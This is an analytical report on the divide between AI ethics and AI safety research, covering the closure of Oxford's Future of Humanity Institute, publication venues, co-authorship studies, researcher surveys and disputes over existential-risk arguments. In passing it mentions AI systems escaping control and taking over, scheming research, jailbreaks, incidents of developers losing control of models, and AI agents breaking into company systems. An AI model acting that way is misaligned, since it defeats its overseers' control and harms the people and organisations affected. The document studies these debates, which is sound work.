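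Two scandals followed. In late 2022 fraud brought down the business empire of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had planned to give heavily to causes like FHI's. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had written in 1996, so he released it himself with an apology. In the email he had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended and investigated him, and that August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

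Senior staff meanwhile discussed saving FHI by appointing a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, or moving to the physics faculty. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Researcher Lewis Hammond learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who told him to return his computer. FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reports that Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform" and Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher, of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy." By Bostrom's account, the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Publicly, the university said only that it regularly reviews its research structures, that FHI had made an important contribution,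 and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work.

Critics paid more attention to the scandals and to FHI's ideas. Anthony (2024) wrote about the institute's contested legacy in *‘Eugenics on steroids’* for *The Guardian*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* suggests that Bankman-Fried's disgrace might have affected the university's attitude, but this is a guess.

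Most of the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and the faculty has not published its own. Still, the freeze began about two years before Bankman-Fried's collapse and the publication of the email, so neither can have started the decline, though both may have made FHI harder to defend. The Oxford Martin School opened its AI governance initiative during FHI's last year, so Oxford wasn't abandoning the subject. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar center in the same faculty whose work looked more like conventional academic research, outlasted FHI. The faculty probably objected to how FHI worked, not to the study of human extinction.

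### Conferences, preprints and forums

Where researchers publish affects who reads them and whether a university will hire them. FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) publish peer-reviewed papers, which count toward an academic career. Many AI safety researchers instead post preprints, which reviewers have not yet checked, or write on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

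*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, gives their reasons. One is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers outside academia have also told David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, or that everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

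The forums are free to read, and a post can get detailed criticism within days, but they are hard to join. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn existing members' trust, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A professional job in AI alignment isn't enough. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "rediscover" published methods. Peer review would catch some of this duplication, although Transformer also describes overworked computer science reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviewing.

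This keeps the communities apart. A sociologist who hopes for tenure gets little credit for a forum post, however widely read, and someone who expects AI to overtake human researchers in two years sees little point in waiting for a journal to publish their work. Work that does cross over may not be welcome. After a LessWrong user posted the abstract and introduction of the article by Ahmed and colleagues, one of the few commenters complained of large blocks of text and no clear main point. The commenter was applying the forum's standards to an academic article, much as Oxford's philosophers had applied academic standards to FHI.

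Putting several disciplines in one venue has its own problems. In Laufer and colleagues' FAccT survey, respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other fields, but only 3.11 for how the mix of reviewers affected the quality of peer review. One respondent complained about people who read a handful of papers from another field and then think they can contribute to it. Some wanted separate tracks and reviewers for each kind of expertise, which would probably improve the reviews but would also separate the disciplines again.

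Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society introduced the *First Monday* issue that included Ahmed's article. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what authors can write in mainstream computer science publications, according to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). If they are right, critics of the industry have a good reason to publish elsewhere, but the people who build AI systems will be less likely to read their work.

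The division between venues isn't strict, though. In 2020 AIES published a version of *The Windfall Clause*, which the Future of Humanity Institute counts among its key papers. The paper proposes that AI companies commit in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped found, tries to bring the safety and ethics communities together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Someone who studies both discrimination and loss of control can present all of that work there, but a hiring committee will still decide how much a presentation there counts.

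### Cambridge's joint institute

In 2023 Cambridge tried to bring researchers together by giving CSER and CFI a common host, the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute also took in the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, where researchers develop AI systems themselves. Its director, Anna Korhonen, wanted people trained in the humanities and social sciences to influence how engineers build AI. The University of Cambridge quotes Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI, as hoping the institute could "almost model a kind of productive pluralism." Under the more modest plan the institute announced, the centers would continue their own work within an "umbrella structure" and collaborate when opportunities arose.

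Three years later, the Institute for Technology and Humanity spends about £6 million a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), and runs master's and doctoral programs. The new projects it announced in the summer of 2026 include AI for Social Good and a Digital Wellbeing Observatory, which sound closer to present concerns than to extinction.

Its researchers also advise governments on the largest risks. Three CFI academics, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, have joined the 60-member scientific panel that advises the EU on general-purpose AI, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The European Commission reports that the panel's members nominated him as chair and held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Korhonen joined a United Nations scientific panel on AI in February, according to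 the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *CHIA Director Professor Anna Korhonen Appointed to UN Panel on AI* (2026).

These appointments show that CFI has prominent experts on advanced AI as well as researchers who study justice and discrimination. They don't show that the two groups work together, because the EU appointed its experts as individuals. CFI and CSER's joint program is better evidence of collaboration, but it is older than the institute. CSER's leadership has also changed. Connelly's post had five years of funding, enough to last until 2028, but the Institute for Technology and Humanity already lists Sonja Amadae as CSER's director.

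The Minderoo centre, which has the clearest present-harms orientation at Cambridge, has never been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and it chose a different host when it moved this summer. Including the Minderoo researchers who study labor and corporate power would have made the institute a much better test of Peters's pluralism, because CFI and CSER had already worked together for years.

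## How separate are the two research communities?

Two recent studies measure how often researchers in AI ethics and AI safety work together or respond to each other. They find that people on one side seldom write papers with people on the other, and that most papers ignore the other side's arguments. The best-known result is that 83% of collaborations stay within one side, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The 83% figure depends heavily on how the study's researchers labeled people.

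### Labeling papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The researchers drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk," and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance." They found at least one keyword in 11,831 papers. They then used a language model to keep only the papers mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

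They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords by the total number of keywords from both lists, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. A paper counted as pure safety only if it scored exactly 1, pure ethics only if it scored 0, and mixed otherwise. They scored authors the same way across all their papers, and excluded anyone with only one paper from the author network.

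| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| Authors with one paper | 8,401 | 6,261 | 1,464 | 16,126 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

The keywords are a crude guide to what someone works on. "Explainability," "robustness" and "testing" count as safety, while "transparency," "misinformation" and "copyright" count as ethics. Someone who studies how to explain loan decisions to rejected applicants could therefore be classified as partly a safety researcher. In a trial on 225 papers that the researchers had sorted by hand, the keywords identified 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. They also wrongly matched 41% of the papers that weren't about safety and 56% of those that weren't about ethics. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined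 whether each remaining paper counted as safety or ethics.

### What the 83% counts

In the author network, a tie joins two people who have written a paper together. *Homophily* is the share of ties that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors.

The overall figure is higher than either group's own figure because each tie between the groups counts against both groups' figures but only once against the overall figure. The percentages imply that for every 100 ties between the groups, there were about 277 between two safety authors and 214 between two ethics authors. On that scale, safety authors took part in 377 ties, 73.5% of them with other safety authors, and ethics authors took part in 314, 68.2% of them with other ethics authors. Of all 591 ties, 491, or 83.1%, were within a group.

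Among the pure authors, 55.1% are on the safety side and 44.9% on the ethics side. If they chose co-authors at random, 30.4% of ties would be between two safety authors (0.551 × 0.551) and 20.1% between two ethics authors, so 50.5% would fall within a group and 49.5% would cross between groups. The actual cross-group share was 16.9%, about a third of what chance would produce.

Roytburg and Miller also tested directly whether chance could explain the homophily. They kept every tie in place, shuffled the labels among the authors 1,000 times, and calculated homophily each time. Random labels almost never produced homophily as high as the real labels did. A second test, which rewired the ties but kept each author's number of ties the same, gave a similar result.

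The two communities are more separate than they would be by chance, but the tests don't show that the separation is unusually large. People generally write with others who study the same thing, and researchers' labels come from the same papers as their co-authorship ties, so co-authors will tend to have similar labels. A comparison with two other neighboring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, would help. If their homophily were also around 80%, the split between ethics and safety would look like ordinary specialization.

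The 83.1% homophily figure is also hard to reconcile with the study's definitions. Pure authors are those who have written only pure safety papers or only pure ethics papers. A pure safety author therefore can't have written a paper with a pure ethics author, so homophily among them would have to be 100%. The cross-group ties must involve people who are not pure in this sense. Perhaps the calculation assigned each mixed author to the side they leaned toward, although the paper describes no such step. If so, the 83.1% would describe people who work mostly on one side, rather than exclusively on it as Roytburg and Miller write. The chance baseline would hardly change, since even a 60 to 40 split between the groups would put it at 52%.

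### Half of the regular authors are mixed

Among authors with two or more papers, 51% have written on both present harms and catastrophic risk, which suggests that the two communities are not sealed off from each other.

The figure overstates how many people regularly work in both fields, though, because someone with ten safety papers, one of which mentions copyright, counts as mixed. People with more papers also have more chances to be counted as mixed. Among authors with one paper, only 9% are. If everyone wrote two papers and drew their topics at random from the study's collection, 59% would be mixed, and with three papers it would be 81%. The real figure is lower than either, so authors do specialize, but many do so only partly. Anyone who quotes the 83% should probably quote the 51% as well.

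### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 people, were on 88.1% of these chains, and the top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58%. The abstract describes the 5% as papers, but the results rank authors.

Most of this concentration has little to do with ethics and safety. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains. In most networks, a few people have far more ties than everyone else, and the shortest route between almost any two members goes through them.

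The researchers then removed the best-connected authors. Homophily rose to 85.8% without the top 100 and to 90.7% without the top 400, who are about 9% of the network. Cross-group ties fell from 17% to 9% of the total, so prolific authors have more than their share of these ties. That is a good reason to worry about what happens when they retire or move to a company that doesn't let them publish.

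Roytburg and Miller's table doesn't support their stronger claim that the links between the fields are extremely fragile and that connectivity falls much faster than in random versions of the network. After they removed 200 authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties.

The distances between the groups are also modest. A safety author and an ethics author are within five co-authorship steps of each other in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when labels are random. Two ethics authors are that close in only 15.0% of pairs, slightly less often than mixed pairs, mainly because safety authors have a denser network. At seven steps, the gap between the groups is no longer statistically significant.

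### Sharing a conference

The two sides often publish at the same conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. It defines safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller do, leaving out general work on robustness and explainability. It found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. About two thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the general conferences, as did nearly all the safety papers. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in the study.

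The share of accepted papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook the share on ethics, which had stayed between 5% and 7%.

Safety and ethics papers still differ when they appear at the same conference. About 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly because the definitions classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. But Silva and Oduro also checked the wording separately from the labels, and found that three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

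In the same data, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about keeping models under control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most were about interpretability, finding ways to break a model's safeguards, or training models to behave well. The study excluded preprints, workshop papers and forum posts, where much of the research on catastrophic risk appears. Still, a typical safety author at these conferences does technical work on today's language models and may have little in common with a researcher at Cambridge's CSER.

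### Shared problems

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship data can't establish that, because people may also write separately when they are interested in different questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the questions that researchers in the two fields study.

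For ethics, they used all 1,775 papers published at FAccT and AIES from 2018 until July 2025. AI safety has no comparable peer-reviewed conference, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They listed the categories of risk each field discusses, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety. One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists. They counted a risk as shared if papers from one field often fit a category from the other.

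Seven kinds of risk stood out:

| Shared risk | What ethics papers emphasize | What safety papers emphasize |
|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can explain | Missing or useless explanations of automated decisions | Understanding and controlling a model's inner workings |
| Wrongly specified requirements | Breakdowns in communication between people and AI | Not knowing how a system works or should work |
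| Poor benchmarks and reproducibility | Fair outcomes | Weak performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
| Inadequate governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
| Undisclosed training data | Where data came from, including copyrighted or abusive material | What a model memorizes and how well it generalizes |
| Changes in data after training | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
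| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and poisoned training data |

Some of these overlaps are closer than others. A test that exposes a bad benchmark is useful to both fields, whatever the benchmark was supposed to measure. But "inadequate governance" is so broad that two papers can both fall under it without being relevant to each other. One person did all the coding, with no independent check, so another reader might have drawn the category boundaries differently.

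The choice of papers also accounts for some of the separation. The ethics papers come from conferences that attract lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists, and many of the safety papers come from laboratories chosen because they work on safety. If Silva and Oduro's count is right, about two thirds of conference papers on ethics appear at general conferences and so are missing from this sample. Those papers are probably more technical and closer to safety research than the ones Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read.

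An earlier version of the study reported that safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. The method represents the meaning of each paper's text as a list of numbers, then measures how similar the two fields' lists are each year. The current version still describes this method, but its main text no longer reports the result. The trend is plausible, since safety researchers now study products that millions of people use, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

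### Four ways of treating the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways researchers respond to the divide. In *radical confrontation*, they try to discredit the other side. In *disengagement*, they don't deal with it at all. In *compartmentalized coexistence*, they acknowledge the other side politely but keep to their own agenda, as when a conference puts fairness and alignment on separate panels. In *critical bridging*, they look for problems to work on together and are open about the disagreements that remain.

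To count these, they had a language model read the full papers, except for 19 that weren't available online. The model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other side's positions and on how far it combines the two sides' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 count as "yes" below.

| Mode | Engages with the other side's positions? | Combines both sides' concerns? | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
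| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |

Almost all the papers (95.4%) are disengaged from the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention it. Confrontation is rare, but it is about four times as common in ethics papers (1.5%) as in safety papers. Safety papers are about twice as likely as ethics papers to show coexistence or bridge-building.

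Bridging is most common in work on whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and social norms, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers is about making models robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers are.

"Disengagement" may be too strong a word for most of that 95%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores show only that a paper doesn't engage. Someone writing about a new way to read a neural network's internal signals has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. As with homophily, there is no comparison with other pairs of fields, and most papers in any science probably ignore neighboring fields.

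"Coexistence" has the opposite problem, because it understates the connection these 72 papers make. To be in this group, a paper has to argue explicitly that the two sides' concerns are connected. Counting these papers with the bridging ones would bring the number that combine the two sides' concerns to 131, or 3.7%, four times the number of confrontational papers.

All the small categories are uncertain. The authors scored 272 papers themselves, and at first they agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which made those scores less independent of the model's. They also checked only 100 of the disengaged papers. If the model had misclassified 3% of all the disengaged papers, that would be about 100 papers, more than the entire bridging category, and the authors would have found only about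 three of them in their sample.

### What the studies leave out about centers

Both studies count papers and authors rather than comparing university centers. A center can employ people from both sides who never write together, or share a project with another center without producing a conference paper.

Most of what the centers produce, from public-records investigations to collections of union contract clauses, doesn't appear in this kind of data. In Silva and Oduro's classification, governance, law and policy account for 183 of the ethics papers and 28 of the safety papers, about 3% of the two fields together, so the overall division between the fields doesn't show how divided governance researchers are. They might be more divided than the rest, because they compete for legislators' attention, or less, because both sides want some of the same powers for regulators. To find out, one would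 have to check who took part in each joint report, hearing or audit.

### Researchers on neither side

Most AI researchers don't belong to either community. About 91% of the papers Silva and Oduro classified were on neither ethics nor safety as they define them, and Roytburg and Miller kept only 6% of the papers they started with.

Surveys of researchers' worries show something similar. For the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a team at University College London analyzed answers from 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers on a large preprint site. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand:

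| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk, alignment, bias, privacy and inequality are the subjects most closely tied to one side or the other. Their shares add up to 19.7%, and since an answer could be counted in up to three categories, at least four fifths of the answers mention none of them. If jobs were added to the list, nearly three quarters would still mention none. Malicious use is harder to assign to a side because it could mean a fake video or a biological weapon.

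In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that the survey suggests AI researchers are not. But respondents could name only one worry, and those who chose jobs may be worried about extinction too. The answers also date from the summer of 2024, long before AI agents began breaking into real companies' systems, and only about 4% of the people invited gave usable answers.

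Surveys that let people name several worries give different results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, many of whom were concerned both about outcomes as bad as extinction and about misinformation or inequality. That survey has its own bias. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that its organizers had not recruited from FAccT or AIES. O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that the organization that ran it focuses on existential risk.

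In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The five they expected to do the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or countries, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information. The list includes concerns from both communities, since AI Now has worked on concentrated power for years and the Oxford Martin initiative has worked on dangerous capabilities.

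The UCL survey contains a hint that the two kinds of worry go together. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, and 5% named privacy. Among those who didn't think so, the figures were 1% and 2%.

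## What do the two sides disagree about, and does one take attention from the other?

AI ethics and AI safety differ less over timescale than over what counts as evidence, how to weigh a risk that nobody can measure, whose harm matters most, and what causes the harm. People often describe the dispute as near term versus long term, which can mislead because discrimination by automated systems could easily outlast the few years in which some safety researchers expect a catastrophe.

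### Four disagreements in one

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, split the usual distinction into four dimensions. *Capabilities* concerns whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones, and *impacts* whether to study effects on society now or far in the future. *Certainty* is how well researchers understand a problem, and *extremity* is how large the harm could be. Each is a matter of degree. Applied to some typical research subjects, they might look like this:

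| Subject | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that rejects older applicants | Current | Immediate | High | Moderate |
| Inequality that today's automated decisions make permanent | Current | Decades away | Low | Large |
| A pandemic that terrorists cause with a model's help | Current or slightly better | Possibly soon | Disputed | Very large |
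| Takeover by a system that escapes control | Much more advanced | Possibly soon | Disputed | Extreme |

"Near-term" describes the hiring software well, and "long-term" was meant for the takeover, but lasting inequality and the pandemic fit neither label. Prunkl, then at Oxford's FHI, and Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's CFI, worried that researchers neglected such subjects. They placed most of their own work in this area, studying the medium- and long-term effects of fairly ordinary AI. They thought AI Now dealt almost entirely with the immediate effects of current systems, while GovAI studied the long-term effects of both current and advanced ones.

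The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity because experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument for worrying about superhuman AI had never assumed it would come soon.

The problems people understand best are seldom the most extreme, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension between certainty and extremity may be a central cause of the divide. The two sides also disagree about moral questions, such as whether people owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and factual ones, such as how fast AI will improve. They disagree, too, about whether anyone can do useful work on the more extreme risks yet. When the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation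 on Mars, he was questioning the usefulness of such work more than the danger.

### The letters of 2023

The disagreement became much more public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023).

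The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four criticized the letter, arguing that the harm comes from what people and companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They wanted rules to make companies more transparent.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament.

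Many critics found it suspicious that the people building the technology had signed. Supporters could reply that companies rarely say their own products could kill everyone. Neither point is strong evidence of the signers' motives, since a warning can be both sincere and good publicity.

### Evidence about a disaster that hasn't happened

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), the most thorough attack on the evidence for existential risk, reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. Many of them defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness and assumed that these would appear as systems improved. Almost none discussed the chips, money or politics that any future AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove or disprove these futures and that readers can judge only how plausible they are.

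One of the few papers they praise is by the philosopher David Thorstad, who examined the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. Thorstad called this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and pointed to hardware limits and falling returns on research. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticizes two well-known 2025 works on similar grounds, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi describes their case as a chain in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and has goals that are lethal to people.

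The catastrophe requires all three steps, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each step had an even chance, given the one before, the chance of all three would be one in eight. A critic might conclude that the catastrophe probably won't happen, while a safety researcher would be horrified that the risk was so high.

The point about consciousness is less damaging than it looks, because a system that pursues the wrong goal skillfully could be dangerous whether or not it has feelings. Work such as the Oxford Martin initiative's on verifying treaties doesn't depend on AI having feelings. Bareis and colleagues also limited their September 2024 search to papers in two academic databases. They did this to find the most rigorous work, but it left out the preprints and forum posts that many safety researchers prefer.

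According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers complain in turn that critics often answer with insults, such as calling a language model "spicy autocorrect," instead of explaining why uncontrollable AI is impossible. The researchers also point out that nobody has a reliable way to give a powerful system goals that match people's.

A better reply to the fear of extinction is that people would have warning. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that AI depends on humans for power plants, chips and data centers, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to chip factories. Building such an economy would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

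This is a serious argument against a sudden takeover. It is weaker against misuse, because a terrorist with an engineered virus doesn't need automated mines. Richards and colleagues accept that AI far short of superintelligence could help kill millions of people. And a checkpoint helps only if somebody notices it and has the power and desire to stop.

### A certain harm and an unlikely catastrophe

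Suppose AI systems that approve medical treatment kill 1,000 people a year by wrongly denying care, and everyone accepts that figure. Suppose advanced AI might also cause a disaster that kills 100 million people. Multiplying those deaths by the chance of the disaster in a given year gives an expected yearly toll:

| Chance of disaster per year | Expected deaths per year | Compared with the certain harm | Chance of ten years without a disaster |
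|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | Ten times larger | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | Equal | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | Ten times smaller | 99.999% |

Two people who agree about everything except the probability will therefore rank the harms in opposite orders. They can't learn from experience who is right, because ten years without a disaster are almost certain in all three cases. To rule out a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, they would need about 300,000 years without a disaster. Even the 200,000 years of human survival that FHI's researchers used to study natural extinction would be too short. The chance also changes whenever companies release better models, so old data would soon be out of date.

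In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, published in 2024, answers them by arguing that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In the paper's example, the threshold is 1 in 100,000 per year. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely," but they don't say whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, which matters a great deal in deciding whether the risk can be ignored.

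They do have a good answer to one version of the argument, which they compare to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, however doubtful his existence, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. Similarly, if someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it more important than everything else, and discussing the evidence becomes pointless. But people don't have to assume that. In the example, the loss is finite, so the certain harm matters more once the disaster is unlikely enough.

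Bareis and colleagues object to the probability estimates themselves. In the papers they reviewed, one pair of authors suggested that a certain way of building AI could cut the risk of existential catastrophe to about 0.05%, while another author concluded that AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100. They argue that such figures make guesses sound scientific and the guesser sound like an expert. That objection is fair, and it also applies to the table above. But a government that refuses to name a number still has to decide how much to spend on the disaster, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as though the probability were below the bar.

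Which harm to work on also depends on how easily each can be reduced. Suppose a given budget could either prevent a tenth of the wrongful denials, saving 100 lives a year, or reduce the chance of the disaster by one percent of its current value. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the second option also saves 100 lives a year on average. The risk of disaster is ten times as large, but it is harder to reduce, so spending the money on either does equal good.

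### Whose harm counts?

Even if the two sides knew how likely a disaster was, they would still disagree on moral grounds. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, meaning that it tries to protect the interests of the greatest number of people, including future ones. Ethics research gives more weight to equality or to the people who are worst off. If the 1,000 people denied care are already poor or ill, and each of their deaths counts triple for that reason, the disaster must be three times as probable before it matters as much. If every death counts equally and the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, the required probability falls to 1 in 8 million. Counting the generations that would never be born lowers it further.

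Ethics researchers suspect that this kind of arithmetic suits the people who do it. Bristow and colleagues quote a critic who thinks AI probably won't hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else. Well-off professors have little to fear from an algorithm that decides benefits claims or from a face recognition search, so extinction may be the only AI risk that feels like a threat to them. The critics also say that the safety community is mostly highly educated white men, who are badly placed to decide what is good for humanity.

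That may well explain what the community overlooks, but it doesn't show whether the risk is real. A pandemic would probably kill poor people first, as disasters usually do. Still, some people in AI safety make the suspicion easy to believe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to separate "mundane issues" such as privacy, algorithmic bias and unemployment from the bigger issues of existential risk and suffering. Those "mundane issues" include harms as serious as spending 17 months in jail because of a false match.

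Critics often target *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Bareis and colleagues describe it as holding that all possible future people are more valuable than those now alive. Most longtermists would instead say that each future life counts about as much as a present one, but that there could be vastly more of them. The distinction matters less for AI policy than both sides tend to think, because anyone who believes that AI has a one percent chance of killing everybody this century has enough reason to act for the sake of people already alive.

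### Uncontrolled systems or concentrated power?

Safety researchers mostly see the root problem as technical, because developers don't know how to make a very capable system do what they want. Many ethics researchers think the developers are the problem. A few companies decide what to build and whom to test it on, and they own much of the infrastructure everyone else depends on. Bareis and colleagues point out that these companies can always get attention by warning that AI might escape control, since they make it. Bareis and colleagues also mention a paper that compares out-of-control AI to the corporate economy, which already manipulates people on a scale no person could.

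The strongest version of this view is that talk of rogue machines shifts blame from people to "the AI", so nobody has to ask who connected it to the internet or who profited. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* even calls the extinction story one that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

But changing who owns AI wouldn't by itself solve the technical problem. A system that ignores its instructions would be just as hard to control in a public laboratory. Breaking up the largest companies could also create more competitors racing to build the next system, and in the FHI model of an AI race, more competitors can make a disaster more likely. The two causes also reinforce each other, because a company under pressure from rivals has less time to test its systems.

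Bristow and colleagues find that both sides blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* combines the two sides' arguments in the question of why private companies should have so much power over something that might cause catastrophe.

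The disagreement has practical consequences in a few cases, such as open release, in which a developer lets anyone download a model. Someone who fears a pandemic or an uncontrollable system may want to restrict open release, since a developer can't recall a model once people have copies. Richards and colleagues warn that such restrictions could make AI less transparent and help monopolies. A government has to choose, and it can't give both communities what they want even if they get along.

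### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of how ethics and safety researchers treat each other in their papers, has tried to show that the two kinds of risk are connected. Her *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a *decisive* risk, in which a powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe, with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms from AI build up and interact. These harms weaken political and economic institutions until a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

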